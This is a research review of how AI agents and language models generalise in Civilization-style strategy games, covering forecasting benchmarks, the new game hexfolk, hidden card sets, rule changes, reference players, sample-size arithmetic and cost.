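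The researchers also revealed one fact about turns 61 to 90 and then asked some of the questions again. When the fact should have moved the probability by more than five percentage points, models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But on average the new forecasts were no more accurate than the old ones, because the changes were the wrong size. This matches the results for interventions in CivWorldBench.

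### Knowing the mechanics or knowing the usual course of a game

If a table of past results beats every model, a model could top the rankings by learning that table. It could learn that most civilizations roughly double their number of cities by a certain turn, or that one wonder rarely appears before another, without learning why. This is the forecasting equivalent of recalling a strategy, and testing on new maps doesn't reveal it because games on new maps follow much the same course.

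Li and colleagues found direct evidence that this kind of knowledge helps. One model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, scored 0.086 higher on quantities when given notes it had written after reading the records of three other games. A primer on the rules made no clear difference (−0.019, with an interval that includes zero). The notes also raised capture, but by about the same amount for placebos as for real edits, so the model became more accurate without becoming better at telling which changes matter.

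Revealing a fact is also an imperfect test of mechanics. If a civilization has lost three cities, it probably has a strong and hostile neighbour, and a forecaster who has seen many games will expect further losses. Deleting three cities from a saved game has different consequences, because the deletion is not evidence about the neighbours. In the notation of the June version of *ForecastBench-Sim*, a forecaster given the revealed fact should estimate P(*Y* | *X*), the probability of *Y* in games where *X* happened. For the deletion, the forecaster should estimate P(*Y* | do(*X*)), the probability of *Y* if someone makes *X* happen.

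Interventions are most informative when the two probabilities differ. A gift of gold doesn't change a civilization's income, and according to the explanation Li and colleagues wrote for some of their tests, the treasury drifts back towards its old trend over tens of turns. Rich civilizations are probably also large and advanced in most games, so a forecaster who relies on that association would instead predict lasting growth. Similarly, revealing the map gives a civilization no settlers or free land, even though civilizations that have explored widely may tend to have many cities.

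Changing the rules would separate the two kinds of knowledge even better, because past games played under the old rules would no longer be a reliable guide. Only one of the eleven interventions in CivWorldBench, the change in disaster frequency, alters a rule. The others change a civilization's possessions, knowledge, personality or attitudes. *ForecastBench-Sim* suggests withholding some of the rules to test whether models can work out an unfamiliar world, but does not run that test.

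A suitable experiment could change how many citizens settlers use up. From one saved game, the researchers would run one branch in which settlers use up two citizens instead of one, one with no change, and a placebo branch that only renames settlers. They would tell the model about each edit and have it forecast how many cities every civilization will have 60 turns later. They could then compare its forecasts with two base rates, one from games under the old rule and one from games under the new rule. If the model recalls how games usually go, its forecasts should stay close to the first base rate. If it works out the consequences of the change, they should move towards the second.

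This would still test knowledge of the built-in AI as much as knowledge of the rules. In the informal trial from 2014, most of the AIs stopped expanding when settlers took more to produce, perhaps mistakenly. A model that worked out the best response could therefore predict the wrong number of cities. The researchers could reduce this problem by describing the AI's decision rules in the prompt, or by asking about direct consequences, such as a city's size just after it produces settlers.

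Li and colleagues also checked intermediate steps by having five models predict the state of the world at several points before the final forecast. In about 5% to 10% of cases, the final forecast beat the trend but the intermediate ones didn't, which suggests that some good answers came more from luck or habit than from a correct picture of events.

The same five models also wrote small programs to simulate the game. This improved GPT-5.6 Sol's capture from −0.53 to −0.24, on only 30 decision points, and worsened it for the other four. Reading such a program would show whether the model had included the price of settlers at all.

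### Good forecasts and good play

A player has to think of a good plan before it can forecast the results, and then has to carry the plan out, while a forecaster who only watches needs neither skill. But an agent that always expands early may win many games without being able to predict how any of them will unfold.

Li and colleagues tested the connection by giving an adviser to a playing agent that ran on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The agent controlled one civilization from turn 60 to turn 210 in 76 worlds. It scored an average of 157.5 without an adviser, 164.0 with forecasts and advice from a second copy of the same model, and 160.8 with Kimi K3 as its adviser. Both gains could easily be due to chance.

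In a shorter test, the agent could revise a plan after receiving advice and then followed the plan for 20 turns. Kimi K3 was the best of the four advisers at ordinary forecasting, but its advice lowered the agent's score by 0.7 points compared with reviewing the plan without advice. Advice from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 raised it by 1.4 and 1.3 points. None of these three effects is clearly different from zero, although the difference between Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 is. The researchers suggest that useful advice depends more on inferring hidden facts and predicting the effects of actions than on ordinary forecasting. With only four advisers tested, this is little more than a reasonable guess.

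Two games that the researchers picked out afterwards show that an adviser's forecasts and its advice can differ in quality. In one, the agent was about to abandon two poorly defended cities because a calculator gave a 100% chance of losing them. The adviser, Claude Opus 5, pointed out that this was the chance of losing them if the enemy attacked. The agent bought one defender and moved another, and on average it kept 3.75 cities instead of 1.75. But Claude's forecast for the original plan was far too optimistic, with a likely range of 132 to 174 points when the actual scores were 83 to 111.

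In the other game, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly judged that the agent was unlikely to lose a city, putting the chance at 7%, but still recommended higher taxes and stronger defences. The agent kept all eight cities with or without this advice. When it followed the advice, it finished eight points lower than under its original plan because it had spent less on research.

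## New games that no model has seen: hexfolk and its relatives

When researchers edit Freeciv's rules, most of a heavily documented game stays the same. They can avoid this by writing a new game that has no guides when the test begins. But then they also have to create opponents and find out how hard the game is.

*Legal Is Not Good* (Lucca, 2026) took this approach with hexfolk, a small Civilization-style game from November 2026. A program can play hexfolk hundreds of times, which is impractical with *Civilization VI*.

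### The game and its scripted players

Two players share an island of 11×11 hexagonal tiles, which the game generates from a seed. Each starts with a capital, one warrior and five stars, the only currency. Cities produce stars, which players spend on four types of unit, six technologies, roads, walls and harvesting nearby resources. Harvesting makes a city grow. Players can also capture neutral villages. At the start of each round, the game rolls two dice and pays a star for every harvested tile with the matching number. A player wins by capturing the enemy capital or by having the higher score after 30 rounds.

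In hexfolk, both players see the whole map, and combat involves no luck. An agent never needs to scout or guess what a rival is hiding, so the game tests planning but not the information-gathering that caused trouble in *Civilization VI*.

Lucca wrote five players that use no AI model. One picks legal actions at random. Another, the rule player, works down a short list: capture something, make a winning attack, keep units at cities, harvest, research, move towards the nearest city it doesn't own, and end the turn. A third, the one-step search, tries every legal action on a copy of the game and picks the one that leads to the best-looking position. The fourth is the game's own AI. The strongest, a roll-out search, plays promising actions forward five turns and takes about 60 milliseconds per move.

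The rule player is the kind of fixed-plan opponent that the *Civilization V* and *VI* experiments lacked.

Lucca also preregistered the protocol, writing down each question and its expected answer before playing the games that would answer it. This makes it harder to reinterpret a disappointing result afterwards. Development and testing used separate map seeds, which makes it harder to tune a player to the test maps, and opponents swapped sides on every test map.

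### Win rates

The table shows the share of games each player won. Scripted players met each other 200 times, and each AI model played 50 games against each opponent. The three language models in the table chose from a numbered list of legal actions.

| Player | Against random | Against the rule player | Against one-step search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll-out search | 100% | 95% | 89% |
| The game's own AI | 98% | 65% | 71.5% |
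| Rule player | 98% | – | 69% |
| One-step search | 97% | 30% | – |
| Nimble (decision model) | 100% | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini (decision model) | 80% | 0% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30% | 0% | Not played |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 0% | Not played |
| Ministral 3B | 2% | 0% | Not played |

A decision model receives a question with a list of options and returns a probability for each option, rather than writing text. Lucca's software played the most likely option. Nimble, from Bespoke Labs, was the only model that could compete with the rule player.

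To allow for luck, Lucca gives each win rate a 95% Wilson interval. For a player that wins a share *p* of *n* games, the interval is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

with *z* = 1.96. Nimble won 20 of its 50 games against the rule player, lost 27 and drew three, which gives an interval of 27.6% to 53.8%. The rule player's own interval runs from 40.4% to 67.0%. Because the two overlap, the protocol treats the players as indistinguishable. They may still differ, since 50 games are too few to detect a moderate difference in strength.

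Lucca couldn't afford to test frontier models, so nobody knows how the best models of December 2026 would do. Their results could be very different, since even the two decision models differed so much from each other.

### Why small models lost to random play

Lucca first had Llama and Ministral write their moves as free text. About 98% of their decisions were invalid, and the referee ended the turn after each one. When they had to choose from the legal actions, they made no invalid moves but still lost every game to the rule player. They also lost to the random player, which Lucca had expected them to beat.

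The random player is not as weak as it sounds, because ending the turn is typically only one of about ten options, so it keeps moving units and spends most of its stars. It took 2.8 actions per turn, excluding the one that ends the turn, compared with 0.9 for Llama and 0.4 for Ministral. Those two models often ended their turns with units idle and plenty of stars unspent. Nimble took about five actions per turn and usually had one star left.

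Passing too soon can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen took almost as many actions as the random player and still didn't beat it.

The order of the options might have been to blame, since "end turn" always came last, so Lucca shuffled the list for Qwen and a locally run copy of Llama. Neither model's win rate changed significantly. Llama still picked the first option shown 62% of the time, compared with the 22% expected from random choice. Much of its play evidently depended on an action's position in the list rather than on reasoning or recalled strategy.

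### What a new game rules out

No model in the test could have trained on hexfolk's rules, its positions or advice on how to play it, which rules out map recall and the most direct kind of strategy recall.

General advice about the genre still applies. Lucca borrowed the economy, technologies and small map from the mobile game *The Battle of Polytopia*, and the numbered resource tiles from the board game *Catan*. A model trained on text about either game could guess that it should capture villages early and guard its cities. The rule player follows a list that would suit many strategy games, and it beats random play 98% of the time without working anything out about hexfolk. A model that only matched the rule player might be relying on the same kind of general advice.

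If a model beat the rule player as often as the roll-out search does, its success would be harder to explain this way. The model would probably have to calculate the results of particular attacks and purchases, using costs and strengths it had never seen.

Losses at hexfolk are also hard to interpret, because the game has no familiar version against which to measure a generalisation gap. The small models might have lost just as badly at a famous game with similar rules, in which case hexfolk's novelty made no difference.

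The novelty is also temporary, because Lucca has published the code, the rule player and the protocol, including the test seed numbers, though not the game logs. A model trained on this material could memorise the rule player's list, and changing the map seeds wouldn't prevent this.

For this reason, Alrashed, Wang and Orabona (2026) keep part of their game in *Cards Against Contamination* secret. In TCG-Bench, two players start with ten life points each and use cards to reduce the other's to zero. The software that runs the game is public, but the 30 cards used for testing are private, and the researchers can replace them if they leak. Models must read the cards to play, so when a model runs on its developer's servers, secrecy depends on what the developer does with the prompts.

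Replacing the cards can also change the difficulty. Against one fairly weak opponent, Qwen3-235B won about 33% of games with the private cards and about 19% with a public set. Alrashed and colleagues say a replacement would keep old and new scores comparable, but this difference suggests they would need to run the same reference players with both sets.

### How much familiar strategy helps

If models lose new games because they lack strategy, exposure to those games should help. Alrashed and colleagues tested this by training a small model, SmolLM3-3B, on 2,000 examples of expert play mixed with 8,000 ordinary training examples. Its win rate rose from 16% to 30%.

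Some of that gain may come from learning the required move format rather than strategy, because the software played a random legal move whenever a model got the format wrong. Formatting also affected Qwen3-235B, which won 33% of its games when the software searched its whole answer for a legal move, but only about 20% under the strict format. A version of SmolLM3 trained on correctly formatted but random moves would have been a useful control.

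Epoch AI tested much stronger models on *Slay the Spire*, a single-player game in which the player chooses a route, fights a series of enemies using a deck of cards, and adds new cards along the way. The original is nearly a decade old, and much has been written about it. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of runs at the basic difficulty, although six months earlier the best models had struggled to win at all. At the hardest difficulty, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20%, Astra won 17%, and the other models won almost none. Ou and Chen (2026) introduced the benchmark behind these results in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*

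To test how much the models relied on prior knowledge, the researchers also used the sequel, which came out in March 2026. Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest difficulty. That difficulty is easier than the original's, so the higher win rate doesn't mean that Astra plays the sequel better. Comparing Astra with top human players roughly corrects for this difference. They win an estimated 85% of runs in the original and about 95% in the sequel, so Astra trails them by 68 percentage points in the original and 60 in the sequel. If its skill had come mainly from guides to the original, it should have fallen further behind in the sequel.

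However, ndwang (2026) points out in *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2* that the sequel has the same basic structure, so much of the old advice about building a deck probably still works. Players had also been writing about the sequel for months by the time of the October test, so although the game is less familiar to a model, it is not unknown.

Playing the original game well doesn't require written strategy. In *Amber Eye*, 8e9f describes a program that started with almost no knowledge of the game's mechanics and learned by playing about 13.8 million games. It won 90 of 100 runs at the hardest difficulty with one of the game's characters. It searched up to 262,000 positions before each move. If the cards changed, it might need a lot of new practice.

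### Misread rules

A model with no strategy for a new game could still work one out if it understands the rules. In *LLMs as Rules Oracles*, Peper, Gandra and colleagues (2026) tested this understanding with LudoBench, a set of 638 questions about five tabletop games. Each question comes with a picture of a game in progress.

The questions have three levels of difficulty. In *Kingdomino*, for example, a territory scores its number of squares multiplied by the number of crowns on them. An easy question asks how many crowns are in the picture. A harder one asks for the kingdom's score, which requires the scoring rule. The hardest asks which new tile would add the most points, so the model has to apply the rule to the kingdom each tile would produce.

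| Type of question | Average of nine models | Human hobbyists |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the board | 63% | 96.7% |
| Applying the rules | 36% | 89.1% |
| Finding the best short plan | 8% | 82.2% |

The models ranged from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, so all of them are well behind today's best. The comparison with people is also somewhat unfair, because the hobbyists could consult the rulebook, while the models' averages include trials in which they had to rely on memory instead.

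These games aren't new, either. *Catan* and *Carcassonne* are famous, and both were probably in the models' training data. LudoBench treats a model as a first-time player but doesn't ensure that the games are new to it.

The fall from 63% to 36% suggests that the models have trouble with rules, but a model that miscounts the crowns will get the score wrong even if it understands the scoring. Comparing rulebook formats gives more direct evidence. The models often did worse with pictures of the rulebook's pages than with the text alone, even though the pictures included diagrams and worked examples. Peper and colleagues found that models often fitted their answers too closely to the examples instead of generalising from them. In these cases, the models were wrongly reusing material from the prompt, not from their training data.

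Hexfolk describes the board in text, so models don't have to read pictures, but small models still broke its rules. In early trials, most of their illegal moves were attempts to train a unit in an occupied city. The rule against this was missing from the prompt, so Lucca added it. In the test games that followed, this mistake still accounted for 75% of Llama's invalid moves and 43% of Ministral's. The models had either misinterpreted the rule or failed to detect that the city was occupied.

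Offering only legal actions prevents this mistake but doesn't correct the misunderstanding behind it. A model can choose a legal move and still fail to account for the stars that harvesting a tile will bring in for the rest of the game.

### Weak planning

The opponent in TCG-Bench uses Monte-Carlo search, as the *Civilization II* program did. For each legal move, it plays *k* random games to the end. The 17 language models won an average of 35.8% of their games with *k* = 1 and 2.5% with *k* = 1,000. The opponent has no built-in strategy, so its strength must come from applying the rules exactly and looking ahead. The same is largely true of hexfolk's roll-out search, although its simulations also use the game's own AI to choose moves.

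Alrashed and colleagues attribute many of the models' defeats to poor long-term planning, because about 60% of the failures they classified were losses on turn 10 or later. But the average game lasted 11.4 turns, so many ordinary defeats would count as late. Their reading of individual games is more convincing. Models often built an early lead and then missed a move that would have won at once. Finding such a move requires only a correct calculation with the cards in play, not a long-term plan or knowledge of the genre.

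Stronger models may fail differently. *『Slay the Spire』最高難易度を最新AIモデルにプレイさせると“後半でやたら苦戦する”との研究。安全第一すぎて死ぬ* (Fujiwara, 2026) reports on a study in which models including GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1 played *Slay the Spire* at its hardest difficulty. They struggled in the later stages and died because they played too safely. They may have made a planning error by underestimating how strong their decks would need to be later, or they may be too cautious in every game.

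Researchers could separate these causes in hexfolk by testing the same model in three ways. To check for misread rules, they could ask it what each action will do before it chooses one. To check for missing strategy, they could put the rule player's list in its prompt. If it still lost to the rule player, it would have trouble carrying out a plan, not just thinking of one. They could also let it try moves on a copy of the game, as the search players do. This would help it plan but also correct any misreading of the rules, so they would need its answers to the first check to tell which had made the difference.

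## What each kind of variation can and cannot show

Researchers who use Civilization-style games to test generalisation can change the map, the players, the units, the rules or the opponents. Most have changed only one or two of these, and few have held out any conditions for testing. The table compares the main studies, and its fourth column lists the simple players or forecasts that show how hard the conditions were.

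| Study | What varied | Held out | Reference | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Civilization II* with the manual | Only the text given to the program | Nothing | Same program without text | 200 per version |
| Qi and colleagues, CivRealm | Maps; also units in mini-games | No separate test scores | None | 50 per language-model agent |
| *SAGA* | One map in the main test, four in the learning test | Nothing | None, only rival agents | 10 per agent |
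| *CivBench*, *Civilization V* | Maps from one script, civilizations, opponents | Nothing | Built-in AI and null agent | 307 with language models |
| *CivBench*, *Civilization VI* | Two fixed maps | Nothing | None | 23 |
| *RuleSmith* | Twelve numbers in the rules | Nothing | Scripted player | 100 per condition |
| *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn*, playing agent | Starting positions | 45 positions | Untrained model | 360 per agent |
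| *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn*, judge | Ruleset | Classic rules | Scoreboard | None; it compares positions |
| Li and colleagues, CivWorldBench | Maps, players, ruleset, difficulty, teams | 250 worlds | Trend forecast | 475 worlds to forecast |
| *ForecastBench-Sim* | Maps, and luck after turn 60 | Nothing | Base rates from other games | 8, each replayed 1,000 times |
| Lucca, hexfolk | Maps, opponents, sides | 100 map seeds | Random, scripted and search players | 50 to 200 per pairing |

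None of these studies had the same agent play before and after a rule change alongside a reference player that could plan under both sets of rules. *RuleSmith* changed the rules, but its only fixed player was a script. Hexfolk has players that plan by searching, but its rules never changed.

Settings outside the table can matter too. According to *Terra Nova*, the *Civilization II* experiments allowed only one victory condition. Players can normally win by conquest or by reaching Alpha Centauri, so this restriction removed the choice of goal, on which language models differed widely in *Civilization V*.

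### New maps

Good play on unseen maps rules out map recall but not strategy recall.

The number of training maps matters a great deal for a reinforcement-learning agent. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* tested agents on Procgen, a set of 16 small games with generated levels. It found that some agents need as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their scores on training levels and on new ones. In many of the games, scores on the training levels also rose once the training set was large enough. The researchers think this is because a varied set contains easy levels that prepare an agent for harder ones.

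Another of their experiments shows how misleading a fixed set of levels can be. Agents always started on the same first level, moved to the next when they succeeded, and went back to the beginning when they failed. They became competent at the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. When the researchers put levels in random order, the agents turned out to have learned almost nothing general. A Freeciv agent trained on one map could likewise improve for weeks while learning little that helps it on other maps.

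The researchers recommended training on 500 levels, or 200 in an easier version, and testing on the full range. Later work kept this protocol and still found gaps between training and test performance. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes a competition that judged entries on four unseen games as well as the 16 public ones, which made it harder to tune a method to the public games. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) reports that leading methods had significant gaps in all 16 public games.

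Procgen agents see images, and the backgrounds and artwork change between levels, so some of their failures may come from misreading the images. An agent that receives Freeciv's state as numbers or text would avoid this problem, though it would have far more to learn about the game itself.

### What random generation leaves out

Kirk and colleagues argue that random generation alone gives researchers too little control. A seed number doesn't measure any feature of the map it produces, so a researcher who wanted to know whether islands cause an agent trouble would have to label the maps afterwards or go into the generator's code.

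A controlled test can isolate the cause of a failure. In Freeciv, a researcher could train an agent on poor land with settlers at the usual price, and on rich land with more expensive settlers. If the agent then failed only when poor land and expensive settlers were combined, the researcher would know that the combination was the problem.

Controlled tests cover only the factors that someone thought to control, so they can miss failures that nobody expected. Random maps can expose such failures, which is a good reason to combine the two, as the survey advises.

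Kirk and colleagues also warn against expecting too much. Values between those seen in training are usually the easiest to handle, values beyond them are harder, and new categories are hardest. There is no reason to expect a standard reinforcement-learning agent to respond correctly to a value it has never met. If settlers now use up six citizens and the agent's observations don't include that number, we can't tell from its failure whether it can reason. A fair test has to give the agent the new rule in a form it can use.

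### More players and more units

Adding players or units tests scaling, meaning whether an agent's method still works when it has more to manage. For example, an agent that runs three cities well may lose track of thirty.

More players also mean longer reports. In CivWorldBench, which used larger maps for worlds with more civilizations, the median prompt for forecasting quantities was 17,900 tokens with three civilizations, 47,600 with six and 78,100 with eight. A model may therefore do worse in the largest worlds because the reports are longer rather than because there are more civilizations. Researchers could check this by padding a three-civilization report with irrelevant detail until it was as long as an eight-civilization one.

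The number of players also changes the difficulty. Equally strong players each win 25% of four-player games and 12.5% of eight-player games, so an agent whose win rate falls from 40% to 20% between the two still wins 1.6 times its equal share. That could mean its skill is stable, but comparing it with a reference player in the same games would give better evidence, because extra rivals also use up land and form alliances.

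Battles allow a cleaner comparison, because going from five units against five to 20 against 20 keeps the sides equal while giving the agent four times as many units to command. It still isn't a pure test of scaling, because luck averages out in larger battles and the better commander should win more of them.

An agent that passes all these tests has shown that its method scales. The method could still be a memorised one, such as always attacking with the strongest unit.

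### New rules

New rules can expose strategy recall, but only if they change which action is best. How much they expose depends on what an agent loses by keeping its old habit:

cost of habit = *V*(best action under the new rules) − *V*(best action under the old rules).

*V* is each action's win rate under the new rules. Suppose settlers take more production to build, so that waiting wins 48% of games and expanding early wins 45%. (The win rates here and in later examples are invented.) An agent that still expands early loses three percentage points, a difference that almost no experiment would detect. If expanding early wins only 20%, the same agent loses 28 points.

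Researchers could estimate this loss before testing any agent by trying each action from the same saved position and playing on many times. The replay software behind *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* could already do this, but its replays mostly rely on the built-in AI, which might not make use of the better action's advantage. A stronger player would give better estimates.

A test also needs rule changes that should *not* make the agent abandon its habit, such as renaming settlers, which should make no difference, or reducing the production needed to build them, which should make the agent expand faster. Without such changes, an agent could pass by doing the opposite of the usual advice whenever it is told that a rule has changed. This is a realistic worry, since most models in CivWorldBench shifted their forecasts about as much for trivial edits as for real ones.

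Changing one rule at a time makes the result easier to interpret. Changing several settings at once, as in CivWorldBench's second set of worlds, helps uncover unexpected failures but makes it hard to tell what caused them.

### Comparing two drops

An agent may win less under new rules because the game has become harder, as the shifts in *RuleSmith* suggest. Researchers can account for this by comparing the agent's drop in wins with that of a planning player, a program that reads the current rules and searches for good moves under them.

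| Player (invented figures) | Wins under familiar rules | Wins under new rules | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Planning player | 50% | 35% | 15 points |

The part of the agent's drop that the planning player doesn't share is

(60 − 40) − (50 − 35) = 5 points.

The comparison suggests that 15 points of the agent's 20-point drop may come from the game being harder, and only the other five might come from a failure to adapt. The drop may therefore be weaker evidence of recall than it looks on its own.

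This subtraction works best when both players are about equally strong under the familiar rules. An agent whose win rate fell from 90% to 75% would also lose 15 points, but its odds of winning would fall from 9:1 to 3:1, a third of what they were, while the planning player's odds fall only to about half. The two drops are therefore equal in percentage points but not in odds. Researchers can reduce this problem by adjusting how much the search program searches until the players are about equally strong before the rules change, since more search usually makes it stronger.

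The planning player also has to look far enough ahead. The *Civilization II* program simulated 20 turns, and hexfolk's roll-out search simulates five. Settlers that use up two citizens may not produce a net gain until turn 43, according to the tile count in the section on rulesets. At the start of a game, a planner with a 20-turn horizon would count the loss and none of the benefit, so it might not expand even where expansion was right.

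The planner also needs a suitable way to judge the positions it reaches. If its programmer tuned that judgement under the old rules, it carries over the old strategy.

### Why a fixed script is a poor reference player

A script uses less compute than a planning player, and a good one, such as the rule player in hexfolk, can be hard to beat. But a script plays the same way whatever the rules are.

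Suppose a script always builds settlers first, and its win rate falls from 50% to 25% when settlers become more expensive. This drop combines the effect of a harder game with the effect of the script's failure to adapt, which is the same failure researchers want to detect in the agent. The agent's smaller drop of 20 points therefore doesn't show that it adapted successfully.

Comparison with a script can also make an agent seem to generalise worse than it does. A script that never builds walls loses nothing when walls stop working, but an agent that had sensibly relied on them would lose some games even if it adapted perfectly.

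Scripts are still useful for estimating how well fixed advice can work. Researchers could run a script and a planning player through several rule changes, then compare an agent's results with both. If the agent did worse wherever the script did, it would probably be relying on remembered strategies. If it kept performing well where the planning player did, it would more likely be working from the rules.

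### How many games a comparison needs

Chance affects all four win rates in the comparison of drops. If each comes from *n* independent games, the standard error of the final figure is

√[(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.65) / *n*] = √(0.9575 / *n*).

With 50 games per condition, the standard error is about 14 points. Two standard errors either side of a 5-point result give a range from −23 to 33, so the agent might have adapted much better or much worse than the planning player.

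For 5 points to equal two standard errors, the standard error must be 2.5 points, so

*n* = 0.9575 / 0.025² ≈ 1,532.

That is about 1,500 games per condition, or 6,000 in all. If the true difference were 5 points, an experiment of this size would reach this threshold only about half the time. Reaching it 80% of the time would take about 3,000 games per condition.

Few of the studies in the table come close. *SAGA* outscored each of its two strongest rivals in at least 72% of pairings, but with ten games per agent neither lead was statistically significant.

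The best way to need fewer games is to choose a rule that heavily penalises habitual play. If the unexplained drop were 20 points instead of 5, about 100 games per condition would make it two standard errors. Researchers can also use the same maps under both rulesets. If a player's results on each map had a correlation of 0.5 across rulesets, the number of games needed per condition would fall from 1,532 to about 770. Running the planning player for enough games to make its own error negligible would, by itself, also cut the agent's games to about 770. Using the same maps as well would cut them to about 380.

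Replaying the same map many times under the same rules is less efficient, because games on one map tend to resemble each other. With *m* games per map and a correlation of *ρ* between them, *n* games are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* played eight games from each of 45 positions. If *ρ* were 0.2, those 360 games would be worth 150.

Balanced starting conditions, such as swapping sides in hexfolk, also help. *Digital Player* (2025) describes 50 Civilization-style matches on random maps, in which four versions of an agent rotated through all 24 ways of assigning them to Rome, Greece, Egypt and the Aztecs. The balance wasn't perfect, because 50 isn't a multiple of 24, but playing the best civilization more often than the others couldn't explain much of any version's record.

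### Cost

Most full games are too expensive and slow to run this many times. *CivBench* reports a cost of $31 to $229 per game of *Civilization VI*, so 1,500 games under each of two rulesets would cost between $93,000 and $687,000. At two to eight hours each, they would take one computer between 250 and 1,000 days.

Even a smaller game requires many model calls. Hexfolk's paid agents made 30 to 136 calls per game, so 3,000 games would take 90,000 to 408,000 calls. All of Lucca's paid experiments together used 61,571 calls.

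Testing single decisions takes far fewer calls to the agent than playing full games. Researchers could take 1,500 saved positions and ask the agent what to build under the old rule and under the new one, which might take as few as 3,000 calls. This would show whether the new rule changes the agent's choice, but not whether the agent can carry out a plan over 200 turns, so researchers would still need to run a smaller number of full games.

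Forecasting saves money in a similar way, because the model answers once and only the game engine has to run repeatedly. The June version of *ForecastBench-Sim* listed many-seed replays as future work, and by November a later version had 8,000 continuations. Testing expensive models on a representative sample also saves money. Li and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 190 decision points, a tenth of their benchmark, and spent about $2,500 on closed models in total.

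### Weak opponents

Built-in opponents limit what a win can show. An agent can beat a weak opponent with a poor plan or a single trick, such as the early rush in the *Civilization II* experiments. Edited rules may make the opponent even weaker.

A search program can be a much stronger opponent than a game's built-in AI. Hexfolk's roll-out search beat the built-in AI in 91% of 200 games. Freeciv has far more moves to search and hides much of the map, so a comparable opponent would be slower and harder to write. The *Civilization II* program shows that search can work in Freeciv, at least on a small map against one rival.

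Agents can also play each other, as in *Digital Player*. The test then no longer depends on a built-in AI, but it can hide a failure that all the agents share. If four equally strong agents all keep expanding after settlers become too expensive, each still wins a quarter of the games. Adding a player that plans ahead would expose the mistake, because that player would win more than its share.

New opponents are also a kind of variation, but researchers have studied them less in these games than new maps. Kirk and colleagues leave them out of their survey. An agent that has learned to exploit one opponent's habits may play well against that opponent on every map and under several rulesets, then play worse against a different one.

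### Choice of score

Win rates are easy to interpret but reveal little about the losing players. The in-game score covers every player but is prone to scoreboard traps, which *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* found in 8% to 68% of pairs across eight strategy games.

Game length also matters. When the researchers extended their Freeciv games from 60 turns to 80, the correlation between current and final score fell from 0.81 to 0.12. Two studies that stop at different turns could therefore rank the same agents differently.

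A rule change can also affect the score directly. For example, if settlers use up more citizens, building them lowers the score further in the short run. Comparing an agent's scores under the old and new rules would then penalise it for playing well.

The *Civilization VI* benchmark divides the agent's final score by the winner's, so an agent that wins gets 1. This puts games of different lengths on one scale, but a losing agent's result depends partly on how large the winner grew.

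Estimated chances of winning, as in the *Civilization V* benchmark, avoid much of the bias towards large empires. But the network that produces them learned from games played under one set of rules. If culture took twice the resources to produce, the network's estimates would still give a lead in culture the same weight as before. Researchers would have to retrain it on games played under the new rules. The built-in AI could supply those games cheaply, but if it played badly under those rules, the network would learn which positions win among players who haven't adapted.
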